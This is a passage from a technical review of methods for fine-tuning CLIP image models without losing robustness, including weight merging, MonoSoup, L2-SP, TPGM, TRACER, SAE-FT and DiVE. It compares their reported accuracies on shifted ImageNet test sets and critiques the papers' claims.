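| CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Average of A, R and Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 63.3% | 31.8% | 67.7% | 42.2% | 47.2% |
| Fine-tuned, mean of the two runs | 78.3% | 24.4% | 58.9% | 41.4% | 41.6% |
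| Plain average of the weights | 79.0% | 26.0% | 61.3% | 43.5% | 43.6% |
| Model Stock | 79.7% | 32.4% | 67.1% | 47.1% | 48.9% |

Averaging the two models raised mean accuracy on the three shifted sets by 2.0 points, and moving that average towards the pre-trained weights added another 5.3. In-distribution accuracy rose by only 0.7 points in each step, so most of the gain on the shifted sets is effective robustness.

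We would expect this if fine-tuning does much the same damage in every run, since averaging the runs cannot remove errors they all share, and the pre-trained weights still contain what the runs lost.

Even so, Model Stock was 0.6 points less accurate on ImageNet-R than the pre-trained model. The gap was larger for CLIP ViT-B/16, where Jang and colleagues measured 77.7% before fine-tuning, 66.4% after it and 71.8% with Model Stock. On the other four shifted sets, Model Stock was more accurate than the pre-trained ViT-B/16, by 0.8 points on ObjectNet and almost 13 on ImageNet-V2.

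The matched comparison covers only one pair of checkpoints and includes no test set where the pre-trained model is weak, such as ImageNet-V2. Returning to the pre-trained weights can help less there, so the split of roughly a quarter to three quarters may not hold on other sets.

### Model Stock compared with large soups

Jang and colleagues present Model Stock as a way to match soups with far less training. They tested two training recipes on CLIP ViT-B/32. With light data augmentation, Model Stock reached 79.9% ID and 51.0% OOD on the five shifted sets, while a greedy soup chosen from 48 models reached 80.4% and 50.8%. With stronger augmentation, Model Stock reached 81.2% and 48.7%, against 81.0% and 50.8% for a greedy soup chosen from 71 models. Under each recipe, Model Stock was slightly ahead on one measure and behind on the other, but it needed only two fine-tuning runs instead of dozens.

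The standard version of Model Stock also merges the two models after every pass over the data and continues training from the result, so it can't be applied to models that somebody else has already trained. Buades and Lisani used the simpler version, which merges finished models once.

The paper's table misreports the linear probe's result for CLIP ViT-B/16. It lists an average of 48.1% on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, but in the original results from Kumar and colleagues, 48.1% is the average for full fine-tuning, and the linear probe averaged 58.1%. Model Stock's 62.4% is therefore about four points better than the linear probe, rather than the fourteen the table implies.

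### The test of 2,415 pairs

Model Stock's geometry comes from runs that differ only in their random seed. Among 2,415 pairs from the public pool, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that many merged models did worse than the better of their two ingredients, both ID and OOD. The models in those pairs differ in learning rate and other settings as well as seed.

A few merged models were far less accurate than the models they were made from. Merging two models with ID accuracies of 76.2% and 76.5% produced one with 13.2%, and OOD accuracy fell from about 37% to 6%. Merging another pair, with ID accuracies of 78.7% and 80.3%, produced a model with 30.4%. High learning rates, which also make plain averages fail, may be the cause. The formula for t also requires updates of equal length, which are unlikely when two runs use very different learning rates. If the lengths differ, the angle alone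 no longer gives the nearest point to any centre.

Most failures were much milder, and some are failures only by a strict standard. Merging the model with the highest ID accuracy (80.4%) and the one with the highest OOD accuracy (50.7%) gave 79.4% ID and 50.5% OOD. This counts as a loss on both measures, although neither ingredient had both of the higher accuracies. The merged model was 2.6 points better OOD than the first ingredient and 1.3 points better ID than the second.

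The gains from merging weak models can be large. Using Model Stock to merge the two models with the lowest ID and the lowest OOD accuracy, which had OOD accuracies of 38.6% and 36.7%, produced a model with an OOD accuracy of 47.8%. Its ID accuracy, 78.1%, was also higher than that of either original model.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues believe that similar updates merge better, and they illustrate this with the layer-by-layer cosines of one successful pair and one unsuccessful pair, picked at random. This is weak evidence for a rule about 2,415 pairs. Plotting the gain against the cosine for every pair, with the learning rates marked, would show whether similarity itself matters or merely identifies runs with moderate settings.

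### LiNeS: scaling by depth

With a single fine-tuned model there is no second update to compare, so a method needs some other reason to treat parts of the network differently. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, use depth. Early layers tend to compute general features and late layers features specific to the task, so they shrink the early updates more. In a network with L blocks, they multiply the update of block j by

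a + b·(j − 1)/(L − 1)

With a = b = 0.5, the factor rises evenly from 0.5 in the first block to 1 in the last.

The first test of LiNeS used CLIP ViT-B/32 models, each fine-tuned for one of eight other classification tasks, such as recognising traffic signs. Fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on the seven tasks a model was not trained for from 48.3% to 38.0%. LiNeS restored it to 48.0%, while accuracy on the trained task fell only from 90.5% to 90.3%. Shrinking the changes to the late layers instead did worse on both. Training with lower learning rates in the early layers also protected the other tasks, but slightly less well, with an average accuracy of 46.9%.

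Wang and colleagues used a = b = 0.5 for all 70 ImageNet models. On average, this raised ID accuracy and accuracy on each of the five shifted sets. Moving the edited models further towards the pre-trained weights then gave a better curve than WiSE-FT alone on every set.

For soups, Wang and colleagues reversed the rule. They set a to 1 and chose b on held-out images, so that the late layers moved further from the pre-trained weights than in the ordinary average. ID accuracy rose from 80.0% to 80.5% for the uniform soup and from 81.0% to 81.2% for the greedy one. They report only ID accuracy for this experiment, and the larger updates could well reduce robustness somewhat.

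### MonoSoup: scaling by direction

MonoSoup, the method that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose, also edits a single model, but it looks inside each layer. Let D be the matrix of a layer's weight changes. Singular value decomposition writes D as a sum of simple patterns,

D = s₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here each u and v is a unit vector, the patterns are orthogonal to one another, and the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … give the patterns' strengths. MonoSoup splits the sum into a strong part, made up of the first k patterns, and a weak part, made up of the rest.

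One version sets k with a fixed threshold, for example the smallest k for which the squares of the first k singular values make up 80% of the total. The automatic version uses the effective rank. It divides each singular value by the sum of all of them, which gives shares pᵢ, and computes

k = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

rounded to a whole number. Ten equally strong patterns give an effective rank of ten, while one dominant pattern gives a value close to one.

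Two numbers then determine how much of each part to keep. The first, q = (s_{k+1}/s₁)², compares the strongest pattern in the weak part with the strongest overall. The second, c, is the size of the weak part divided by the size of D, where size means the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The factors are

λ_weak = q + (1 − q)·c  and  λ_strong = 1 − λ_weak

Take a hypothetical layer with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1. Its effective rank is 3.4.

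| Split | q | c | Factor for the strong part | Factor for the weak part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After three patterns, near the effective rank | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| After two patterns, from the 80% threshold | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The two factors always add up to 1, so both parts normally shrink. MonoSoup is therefore another way of moving back towards the pre-trained weights. If both factors were 0.5 in every layer, it would be the same as WiSE-FT with α = 0.5. The 80% version can come close to that. In a layer with many weak patterns, the split falls almost exactly at 80%, so c is about √0.2 = 0.45. If q is small, the factors are about 0.55 and 0.45. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a larger average difference of about 0.35, which corresponds to factors of roughly 0.68 and 0.32.

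After fine-tuning on ImageNet, removing the weak patterns lowered both ID and OOD accuracy, even when the remaining patterns held 95% of the total. Some other merging methods do remove weak patterns. On 20 smaller classification tasks, keeping 5% of the patterns was enough to preserve nearly all of the accuracy.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues conclude that the weak patterns carry information needed for robustness. They also found that a model with only the weak part of the update has features closest to the pre-trained model's. This second finding proves little, because the weak part changes the weights only slightly, and any small change would leave the features nearly as they were. A fairer test would compare the weak part with the strong part scaled down to the same size.

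### The headline result

According to the paper, MonoSoup can use a single checkpoint to match or exceed soups. The table compares MonoSoup with LiNeS and WiSE-FT on four of the 70 models. Each cell shows ID accuracy followed by OOD accuracy on the five shifted sets, in per cent.

| Starting checkpoint | Fine-tuned | MonoSoup, automatic | MonoSoup, 80% threshold | LiNeS | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
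| Highest OOD accuracy | 78.11 / 50.67 | 78.21 / 50.91 | 78.29 / 51.60 | 78.25 / 51.56 | 78.12 / 51.54 |
| Highest ID accuracy | 80.38 / 47.96 | 80.34 / 48.94 | 80.03 / 49.95 | 80.46 / 49.10 | 78.73 / 49.12 |
| Lowest ID accuracy | 74.99 / 38.64 | 77.38 / 45.22 | 77.76 / 46.54 | 77.31 / 44.96 | 78.00 / 45.75 |
| Lowest OOD accuracy | 76.53 / 36.71 | 78.03 / 42.78 | 78.55 / 44.21 | 78.13 / 41.33 | 77.11 / 45.20 |

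The claim rests on the 51.60% in the first row, which is higher than the greedy soup's 50.7% and the uniform soup's 51.4%. But the starting checkpoint, the most robust of 70, already had 50.67%, so MonoSoup added only 0.93 points. Finding that checkpoint requires labelled images from the shifted sets and the 70 training runs that MonoSoup is meant to avoid. The 51.60% also comes from the version with a fixed threshold. The automatic version, which has no settings to tune, added only 0.24 points.

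Without shifted images, the realistic choice is to start from the checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy. From that checkpoint, the automatic version reaches 48.94% and the fixed threshold reaches 49.95%, both lower than either soup. The greedy soup also has higher ID accuracy.

The largest gains, of almost eight points, are on the two weakest checkpoints. These models had an OOD accuracy of 46.2% before full fine-tuning, so MonoSoup brings one of them back to about where it started, while the other is still two points lower. The edit takes about three seconds and needs no data, which makes it useful for repairing a public model that somebody fine-tuned badly, but better fine-tuning settings would have avoided much of the damage.

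The automatic version also raised OOD accuracy only slightly for a ConvNeXt pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, from 55.85% to 56.07%, while the 80% threshold reached 56.70%. The paper's statement that the automatic version matches or exceeds a well-chosen threshold does not fit these results.

### Comparison at equal ID accuracy

In the first row of the table, WiSE-FT, LiNeS and MonoSoup with the fixed threshold have ID accuracies between 78.1% and 78.3%, and their OOD accuracies differ by at most 0.06 points. Plain interpolation therefore almost exactly matches the headline result, although Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues chose its mixing coefficient by OOD accuracy.

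Starting from the checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy, LiNeS has slightly higher ID and OOD accuracy than automatic MonoSoup. MonoSoup with a fixed threshold is 0.85 points better than LiNeS OOD but 0.43 points worse ID. MonoSoup's advantage is clearer on the least robust checkpoint, where the automatic version is 1.5 points better than LiNeS OOD at nearly the same ID accuracy.

A second comparison uses two public checkpoints from the Model Stock project, probably the same two that Buades and Lisani merged. MonoSoup's advantage is more consistent here.

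| Method | First checkpoint, ID / OOD | Second checkpoint, ID / OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 78.1 / 46.7 | 78.3 / 46.9 |
| WiSE-FT | 78.8 / 52.5 | 78.8 / 52.6 |
| LiNeS, a = b = 0.5 | 78.9 / 51.1 | 79.0 / 51.1 |
| MonoSoup | 78.9 / 53.1 | 78.9 / 53.2 |

At nearly equal ID accuracy, MonoSoup's OOD accuracy is 0.6 points higher than that of plain interpolation (WiSE-FT) and about two points higher than that of LiNeS. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, LiNeS comes within about a point of MonoSoup but loses a little ID accuracy. Averaged over all 70 models, MonoSoup followed by further interpolation also gave a better curve than the other two methods on each of the five shifted sets. Scaling by direction therefore seems to have some benefit of its own, but WiSE-FT alone gained 5.8 of MonoSoup's 6.4 points on the first checkpoint.

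Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also averaged the two checkpoints and applied MonoSoup to the result, which gave 79.0% ID and 53.8% OOD accuracy. The second training run therefore added about 0.6 points of OOD accuracy compared with training once and moving the weights back towards their pre-trained values.

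## Keeping training close to the pre-trained model

WiSE-FT, Model Stock and MonoSoup repair a model after fine-tuning. Other methods change the training itself so that it does less damage. They add a term to the loss, or a rule to the training step, that limits how far the model moves from the pre-trained model. The limit can apply to the weights, the kind of loss, the outputs or the features.

### Limits on the weights

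Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. L2-SP, which Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed in 2018, pulls the weights towards their pre-trained values θ₀ instead:

loss = classification loss + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖²

The number λ sets the strength of the pull toward the pre-trained model. The method needs no extra data and almost no extra compute, but it does need memory for a second copy of the weights.

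Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 with and without this penalty, using three random seeds each. The penalty raised accuracy by 0.1 points on ImageNet-V2, 0.2 on ImageNet-R, 0.3 on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.5 on ImageNet-A. These gains are about as large as the differences between seeds. The penalty may have been too weak. In a small experiment, the same team trained a network to recognise digits and then fine-tuned it on a task based on their colour. Plain fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on the original digits by about 38 points, and L2-SP reduced that loss to about 14.

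A penalty discourages large changes, whereas a projection rules them out. TPGM ("trainable projected gradient method") sets a maximum distance γ for each layer. Whenever a training step takes a layer further than that from its pre-trained weights, TPGM moves it back to the limit:

θ ← θ₀ + (γ / ‖θ − θ₀‖)·(θ − θ₀)

Moving a layer's weights θ back to a distance γ from the pre-trained weights θ₀ is a WiSE-FT step for that layer, with α = γ/‖θ − θ₀‖, except that training continues from the result. TPGM learns the limit γ for each layer from held-out images, which takes extra passes through the network. FTP ("fast trainable projection") saves time by learning the limits from the ordinary training batches.

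Selective projection decay (SPD) is a form of weight decay that pulls a layer back toward its pre-trained weights only if the latest training step points against the direction in which the layer has moved from those weights. The condition is −g·(θ − θ₀) < 0, where g is the gradient for the layer, θ is its current weights and θ₀ is its pre-trained weights.

Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, tested TPGM and SPD on CLIP ViT-B/32, though not FTP.

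| CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 63.4% | 56.5% | 68.8% | 32.7% | 41.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.9% | 63.8% | 60.9% | 22.5% | 43.3% |
| TPGM | 74.1% | 63.2% | 64.8% | 32.4% | 42.7% |
| SPD | 73.7% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 32.1% | 42.6% |
| WiSE-FT | 70.2% | 61.1% | 63.8% | 32.6% | 43.3% |

Both methods scored almost ten points higher than plain fine-tuning on ImageNet-A and about four points higher on ImageNet-R. They lost about a point or less on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, and about a point of in-distribution accuracy. On ImageNet-R they were still four points below the pre-trained model.

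TPGM also looks better than WiSE-FT here, but the comparison is uneven. Chopra and colleagues measured how far each model's weights had moved, relative to the size of the pre-trained weights, and found 0.38 for plain fine-tuning, 0.11 for TPGM and 0.08 for WiSE-FT. An interpolated model's weights have moved exactly α times as far as the fine-tuned model's, so if WiSE-FT started from the same fine-tuned model, its α was about 0.2. That is well below the usual 0.5 and would explain WiSE-FT's low ID accuracy.

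### Keeping the pre-training loss

Plain fine-tuning swaps CLIP's contrastive loss for the standard classification loss and usually updates only the image part of the model. FLYP ("fine-tune like you pre-train"), by Goyal and colleagues (2023), keeps the contrastive loss. It turns each label into a description such as "a photo of a dog" and trains both parts of CLIP to match images with descriptions. For a batch of B images with features fᵢ, whose descriptions have features gᵢ, the loss is

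L = −(1/2B) · Σᵢ [ ln( e^(fᵢ·gᵢ/τ) / Σₖ e^(fᵢ·gₖ/τ) ) + ln( e^(fᵢ·gᵢ/τ) / Σₖ e^(fₖ·gᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first logarithm rewards picking the right description for an image, and the second rewards picking the right image for a description. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss separates similar scores.

FLYP lets both weights and features change, and relies on the pre-training loss to make those changes less harmful. It needs no extra images, but training the text encoder takes additional compute and memory.

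### Matching a teacher

Self-distillation keeps the model's outputs close to those of a second network, called the teacher. Both networks process the same images, and the loss penalises differences between their outputs. In the simplest version, the teacher is a frozen copy of the pre-trained model. In experiments by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, this version raised average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch from 57.1% to 59.6% but lowered in-distribution accuracy by 0.8 points.

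The same team argues from a linear model that matching outputs preserves knowledge better than L2-SP. In that model, the fine-tuned solution in each direction of the input space is a mixture of the pre-trained solution and the solution that fits the new data. With output matching, the pre-trained share is λ/(1 + λ) in every direction that the training data covers. With L2-SP, it is λ/(s² + λ), where s² measures how much training data lies in that direction. If λ = 1, output matching keeps half of the pre-trained solution in all of those directions, while L2-SP keeps 10% of it where s² = 9 and 80% where s² = 0.25.

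In Asadollahzadeh and colleagues' formula, L2-SP has a pre-trained share of 100% where s² = 0, so it leaves uncovered directions unchanged, just as output matching does. It also keeps a larger pre-trained share in thinly covered directions than in well-covered ones, which seems desirable for robustness. This contradicts their description of L2-SP as blending all directions without structure. The linear theory therefore gives no general reason to prefer output matching. The experiment doesn't show which method is better either, because the two ended at different ID accuracies.

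A frozen teacher limits forgetting of the old task, but it also limits learning of the new one. CaRot (Oh et al., 2024) instead uses an EMA of the student's weights as the teacher. It combines self-distillation from this teacher with the FLYP loss and a penalty based on singular values. Because the EMA follows the student, the difference between them shrinks during training, and so does the teacher's influence.

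TRACER replaces the EMA with an average over the whole training run. At step t of T, the teacher's weights ψ become

ψ ← (1 − ω)·ψ + ω·θ,  with ω = κ(t) / (κ(0) + … + κ(t))

The function κ is proportional to 1/√(u(1 − u)), where u is the share of training completed, so it gives most weight to the beginning and the end. When training finishes, about 20% of the teacher comes from the first tenth of the run, when the weights were still close to the pre-trained ones. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues found that the difference between teacher and student outputs stayed larger and steadier than with an EMA.

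TRACER uses the contrastive loss plus four matching terms. The two that worked best when used alone match the features and the pattern of similarities within a batch, so the method constrains features as well as outputs. One pass over ImageNet took about 22 minutes on an H100 GPU, compared with 16 for plain fine-tuning and 29 for CaRot. Neither TRACER nor CaRot needs extra data.

The theory behind TRACER does not explain its gains. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues prove that, in the linear model, the student converges to the best solution for the new data in the directions that the data covers and keeps the pre-trained weights in all others. They showed earlier that plain fine-tuning converges to the same point. Any advantage must therefore come from stopping before convergence or from differences between real networks and linear ones.

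### Limits on the features

CAR-FT ("context-aware robust fine-tuning"), by Mao and colleagues (2024), preserves the model's sense of what kind of picture it is looking at. It compares an image's features with text features for a set of contexts, such as "a sketch of" or "a photo of", and turns the similarities into a probability for each context. The loss is

L = classification loss + λ·D(p₀(x), p(x))

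where D measures the difference between the context probabilities of the frozen pre-trained model, p₀, and those of the model in training, p. The text part stays fixed. The method needs an extra pass through the frozen image part at each step, but no extra data.

A more direct approach penalises any change in the features. The penalty is λ‖Δr‖², where Δr = r − r₀ is the difference between an image's features during fine-tuning (r) and before it (r₀). This treats useful and harmful changes alike. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) presents SAE-FT, which tries to tell them apart with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites features as a combination of a few recognisable patterns from a large dictionary.

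For ViT-B/16 the dictionary has 2,048 patterns, and each image may use 16 of them. An encoder picks the patterns and their strengths s, and a decoder matrix W turns them back into approximate features W·s. Morelli and colleagues train the autoencoder on the pre-trained model's features for the ImageNet training images and then freeze it. During fine-tuning they add

λ₁·‖Δr − W·Δs‖² + λ₂·(1/p)·Σ |sₖ|

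where Δs is the change in strengths, p is the size of the dictionary, and the sum covers only patterns that were inactive for that image before fine-tuning. The first part discourages changes that the dictionary cannot express, and the second discourages new patterns. The model remains free to change the strength of patterns already present. In one example, the pre-trained model took a pirate ship for a schooner. After fine-tuning, the "schooner" pattern was still active, but the "pirate ship" pattern had become stronger.

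Preparing the autoencoder took about 70 minutes on one A100 GPU, compared with about 18 hours for ten epochs of fine-tuning. Training steps were only about 2% slower than plain ones, but the frozen copy of the image encoder used almost 600 MB of GPU memory.

The autoencoder adds almost no accuracy on the shifted ImageNet sets. The plain penalty λ‖Δr‖² reached 82.8% ID accuracy and an average of 64.5% on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, while SAE-FT reached 82.9% and 64.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between seeds on both. Halving or doubling the size of SAE-FT's dictionary without retuning the penalties lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A by about four points. Morelli and colleagues accept that the gain over generic penalties is marginal and present interpretability as the main benefit. SAE-FT did score higher on iWildCam, where CLIP is weak, with 38.1 OOD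 against 34.7 for the plain penalty, though its three runs varied by 1.6.

*Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiVE, which lets features move as long as they all move together, so the distances between them stay the same. It adds two penalties to the FLYP loss, ‖u − m‖² + ‖v − m‖² and ‖u − v‖². Here u is the change in an image's features, v is the change in its caption's features, and m is a running average of all such changes.

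DiVE measures these changes on three million captioned web images from the CC3M collection, which it needs in addition to ImageNet. With only 8,000 captioned images, its average accuracy on the five shifted sets fell from 63.2% to 60.6%, not far above FLYP's 59.5%. The extra data also helps with unrelated tasks. On ten other classification datasets, the pre-trained model averaged 66.0% and DiVE 63.7%, whereas FLYP fell to 49.5% and plain fine-tuning to 35.7%.

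Suzuki and colleagues argue that forcing feature changes to zero restricts the model too much, because SnD, a method that does this on the CC3M images, did worse than DiVE. Results for the plain feature penalty in the SAE-FT experiments contradict this. The penalty works in much the same way as SnD but uses the ImageNet images, so it needs no extra data. Its average on the four sets above is within 0.2 points of DiVE's, and its ID accuracy is slightly higher. SnD's lower score may therefore be due more to its strength setting, which Suzuki and colleagues took from earlier work, or to its choice of images.

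### Penalising complicated outputs

The simplicity penalty in Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, makes no reference to the pre-trained model. It takes two training images, blends them in different proportions and measures how irregularly the model's output changes along the way. A polynomial P fitted to the output gives

P = c₀T₀ + c₁T₁ + c₂T₂ + c₃T₃  and  ED = |c₁| + 2|c₂| + 3|c₃|

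where Tₖ is a standard (Chebyshev) polynomial of degree k. ED stands for "effective degree". If the probability of a class rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, then c₁ = 0.5 and ED is 0.5. A slightly S-shaped rise with c₁ = 0.55 and c₃ = −0.05 has an ED of 0.70. The training loss is the classification loss plus λ times the average ED. At the two ends of each path, the method uses the true labels instead of the model's outputs.

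The extra blended images roughly double the time per training step, from 0.44 to 0.90 seconds for CLIP. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two CLIP models with three seeds each. The spread in the table is the larger of the standard deviations with and without ED.

| Test set | Gain in points, ViT-B/16 | Spread | Gain in points, ViT-B/32 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | +1.15 | 0.27 | +1.16 | 0.18 |
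| ImageNet-R | +0.98 | 0.24 | +1.46 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet-A | +3.18 | 0.66 | +1.55 | 0.37 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +2.08 | 0.32 | +1.38 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | +0.62 | 0.14 | +0.79 | 0.17 |

Every gain is at least four times the spread, so chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain the gains. ID accuracy for ViT-B/16 also rose, by 0.84 points. At the usual rate, that increase alone would raise ImageNet-V2 accuracy by about 0.9 points, which accounts for most of the gain on that set.

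The simpler feature can also be the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of cars and trucks, so that either half identified the class. With or without ED, the network relied almost entirely on the digits, and scrambling them reduced accuracy to 48%. ED would therefore not stop a network from recognising hummingbirds by the bird feeder beside them if the feeder were the simpler cue.

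### Results on CLIP ViT-B/16

The table groups the methods by the paper that reports them, because each paper compares its method with a different plain fine-tuned model. Morelli and colleagues took their figures for WiSE-FT from Wortsman and colleagues, and those for plain fine-tuning, FLYP, CAR-FT and CaRot from another paper. The last column gives the average over the four shifted sets shown.

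| Method | Reported by | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | Sketch | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Morelli and colleagues | 68.3% | 61.9% | 77.7% | 50.0% | 48.3% | 59.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | Morelli and colleagues | 81.3% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 44.5% | 49.1% | 59.1% |
| FLYP | Morelli and colleagues | 82.6% | 72.7% | 71.4% | 48.5% | 49.8% | 60.6% |
| CAR-FT | Morelli and colleagues | 81.9% | 72.8% | 75.6% | 50.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |
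| CaRot | Morelli and colleagues | 83.1% | 74.3% | 76.2% | 51.3% | 51.9% | 63.4% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | Morelli and colleagues | 81.7% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 64.4% |
| SAE-FT | Morelli and colleagues | 82.9% | 73.9% | 78.5% | 52.6% | 53.4% | 64.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | Asadollahzadeh and colleagues | 82.8% | 72.6% | 68.5% | 39.2% | 48.0% | 57.1% |
| L2-SP | Asadollahzadeh and colleagues | 82.9% | 72.6% | 68.8% | 39.7% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
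| CAR-FT | Asadollahzadeh and colleagues | 83.3% | 74.0% | 75.4% | 49.5% | 53.0% | 63.0% |
| CaRot | Asadollahzadeh and colleagues | 83.2% | 74.1% | 77.7% | 51.6% | 52.7% | 64.0% |
| TRACER | Asadollahzadeh and colleagues | 82.8% | 74.1% | 79.3% | 54.7% | 53.7% | 65.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | Suzuki and colleagues | 81.3% | 71.2% | 66.1% | 37.8% | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| DiVE | Suzuki and colleagues | 82.5% | 73.8% | 77.3% | 54.9% | 52.9% | 64.7% |
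| Plain fine-tuning | Zhang and colleagues | 81.4% | 70.9% | 65.3% | 36.6% | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| ED | Zhang and colleagues | 82.2% | 72.0% | 66.3% | 39.8% | 47.5% | 56.4% |

(For CaRot, Morelli and colleagues print an average of 63.7%, but their four figures average 63.4%.)

The four plain fine-tuned models differ by up to 4.5 points on average and by almost eight on ImageNet-A, although all started from a pre-trained model with the same scores. DiVE's gain of more than nine points and SAE-FT's gain of more than five therefore lead to nearly the same final accuracy. Such differences can occur even when results vary little between seeds. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report two sets of results for LP-FT, which average 61.3% and 59.4% on these four test sets, although the spread between seeds is no more than about 0.3 points on any of them.

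CAR-FT, CaRot, TRACER, SAE-FT and DiVE all improve on plain fine-tuning in the same paper on all four test sets. All five gain most on ImageNet-A, second most on ImageNet-R and least on ImageNet-V2. FLYP clearly improves accuracy on ImageNet-A, but its gain on ImageNet-R depends on the baseline, with 0.1 points in one paper and 2.8 in the other. TRACER scores three points higher than CaRot on ImageNet-A and one to two points higher on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but no higher on ImageNet-V2.

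Matching the pre-trained model is hardest on ImageNet-R, where only TRACER, SAE-FT and WiSE-FT clearly beat it. DiVE is 0.4 points below the pre-trained model on this set, CAR-FT about two and FLYP about six. ED is still more than ten points below it on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On ObjectNet, TRACER scored 58.3%, compared with 56.6% for CaRot and 54.2% for the pre-trained model, and DiVE raised accuracy from 53.3% to 56.9%.

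### Whether the gains survive interpolation

Interpolation also moves a model back towards its pre-trained weights, so it may provide the same benefit as these training methods. A method could then beat plain fine-tuning by several points but add nothing once WiSE-FT is applied to both models. A fair test is to interpolate every model, including the plain fine-tuned one, with its pre-trained weights and compare the curves over the whole range of α.

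Zhang and colleagues ran this test for ED, plotting ID accuracy against average accuracy on the five shifted sets. The ED curve had the better trade-off across the range, but its advantage must disappear as α approaches 0 because both curves start from the same pre-trained model. The plot shows only the average, so the advantage may not hold on every test set.

ED improves accuracy on the shifted sets much less than interpolation does. Zhang and colleagues followed the recipe of Wortsman and colleagues, and their plain ViT-B/16 averaged 53.7% on the five shifted sets, close to the 53.8% in the original study. ED raised this to 55.3%, whereas interpolation at α = 0.5 raised it to 63.0% in the original study, without extra training. ED is therefore worth considering as an addition to WiSE-FT, for users who can accept twice the training time.

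Morelli and colleagues compare their finished SAE-FT model with WiSE-FT, which interpolates between the weights of the pre-trained model and a plainly fine-tuned one. SAE-FT's average accuracy on the four shifted test sets is 0.2 points higher. It gains 1.1 points on ImageNet-V2 and 0.4 on ImageNet-A, but loses 0.2 on ImageNet-R and 0.5 on ImageNet-Sketch. Its ID accuracy is 1.2 points higher, and an increase of that size would normally come with a gain of about 1.3 points on ImageNet-V2. SAE-FT therefore offers higher ID accuracy at nearly the same average OOD accuracy, but no clear gain in effective robustness. Results were similar on SigLIP2, a newer model also pre-trained on images and text. There, SAE-FT beat WiSE-FT by 0.5 points in ID accuracy and 0.2 on the four-set average, with no gain on ImageNet-A and a loss of 0.3 on ImageNet-Sketch.

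TRACER has a slightly larger lead, beating WiSE-FT by 1.1 points both in ID accuracy and on the four-set average. It is 2.5 points better on ImageNet-A, 1.3 better on ImageNet-V2 and 0.6 better on ImageNet-R, but 0.2 worse on ImageNet-Sketch. However, the two methods' results come from different teams, and the plain model had an ID accuracy of 81.3% in the WiSE-FT experiments and 82.8% in the TRACER experiments. If interpolation added the same 0.4 points to the stronger model as it did to the weaker one, it would reach 83.2%, and TRACER would no longer lead in ID accuracy.

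SAE-FT may gain less from interpolation than plain fine-tuning does, because averaging helps when the pre-trained and fine-tuned models make different errors, and SAE-FT keeps the features very similar to the pre-trained model's. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical apart from rotation and scaling, SAE-FT's features scored 0.99, compared with 0.40 for plain fine-tuning and 0.83 for WiSE-FT. Yet WiSE-FT has almost the same average OOD accuracy as SAE-FT, so preserving the features more completely does not by itself make a model more robust. Suzuki and colleagues report that DiVE, which also preserves the features' geometry, can still benefit from interpolation.

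Morelli and colleagues also tried interpolation on iWildCam, where earlier studies disagreed about its effect. It gave an OOD score of 30.8 at α = 0.5 and 33.1 at the best value, α = 0.8, compared with 35.6 for plain fine-tuning. This gap is weak evidence against interpolation, because the plain fine-tuning result comes from another paper and the model that Morelli and colleagues interpolated was probably weaker. Since α = 1 is the fine-tuned model itself, the best mixture cannot score lower than the model it came from.

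## Augmentation, regularisation and optimiser changes

Most of the methods in the previous section keep a model close to its pre-trained version. Augmentation, regularisation and optimiser changes are older methods that do not refer to the pre-trained weights. Augmentation alters the training images, regularisation discourages certain kinds of solution, and the optimiser determines how each training step changes the weights. All three also work on networks trained from scratch, and researchers first tested most of these methods on such networks. Those results may not carry over to fine-tuning, because a network trained from scratch has no robustness from pre-training to lose.

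### How augmentation changes the images

Cutout blanks out a random square in each training image. Mixup blends two images, x₁ and x₂, and their labels, y₁ and y₂, in the same proportion:

x = λ·x₁ + (1 − λ)·x₂  and  y = λ·y₁ + (1 − λ)·y₂

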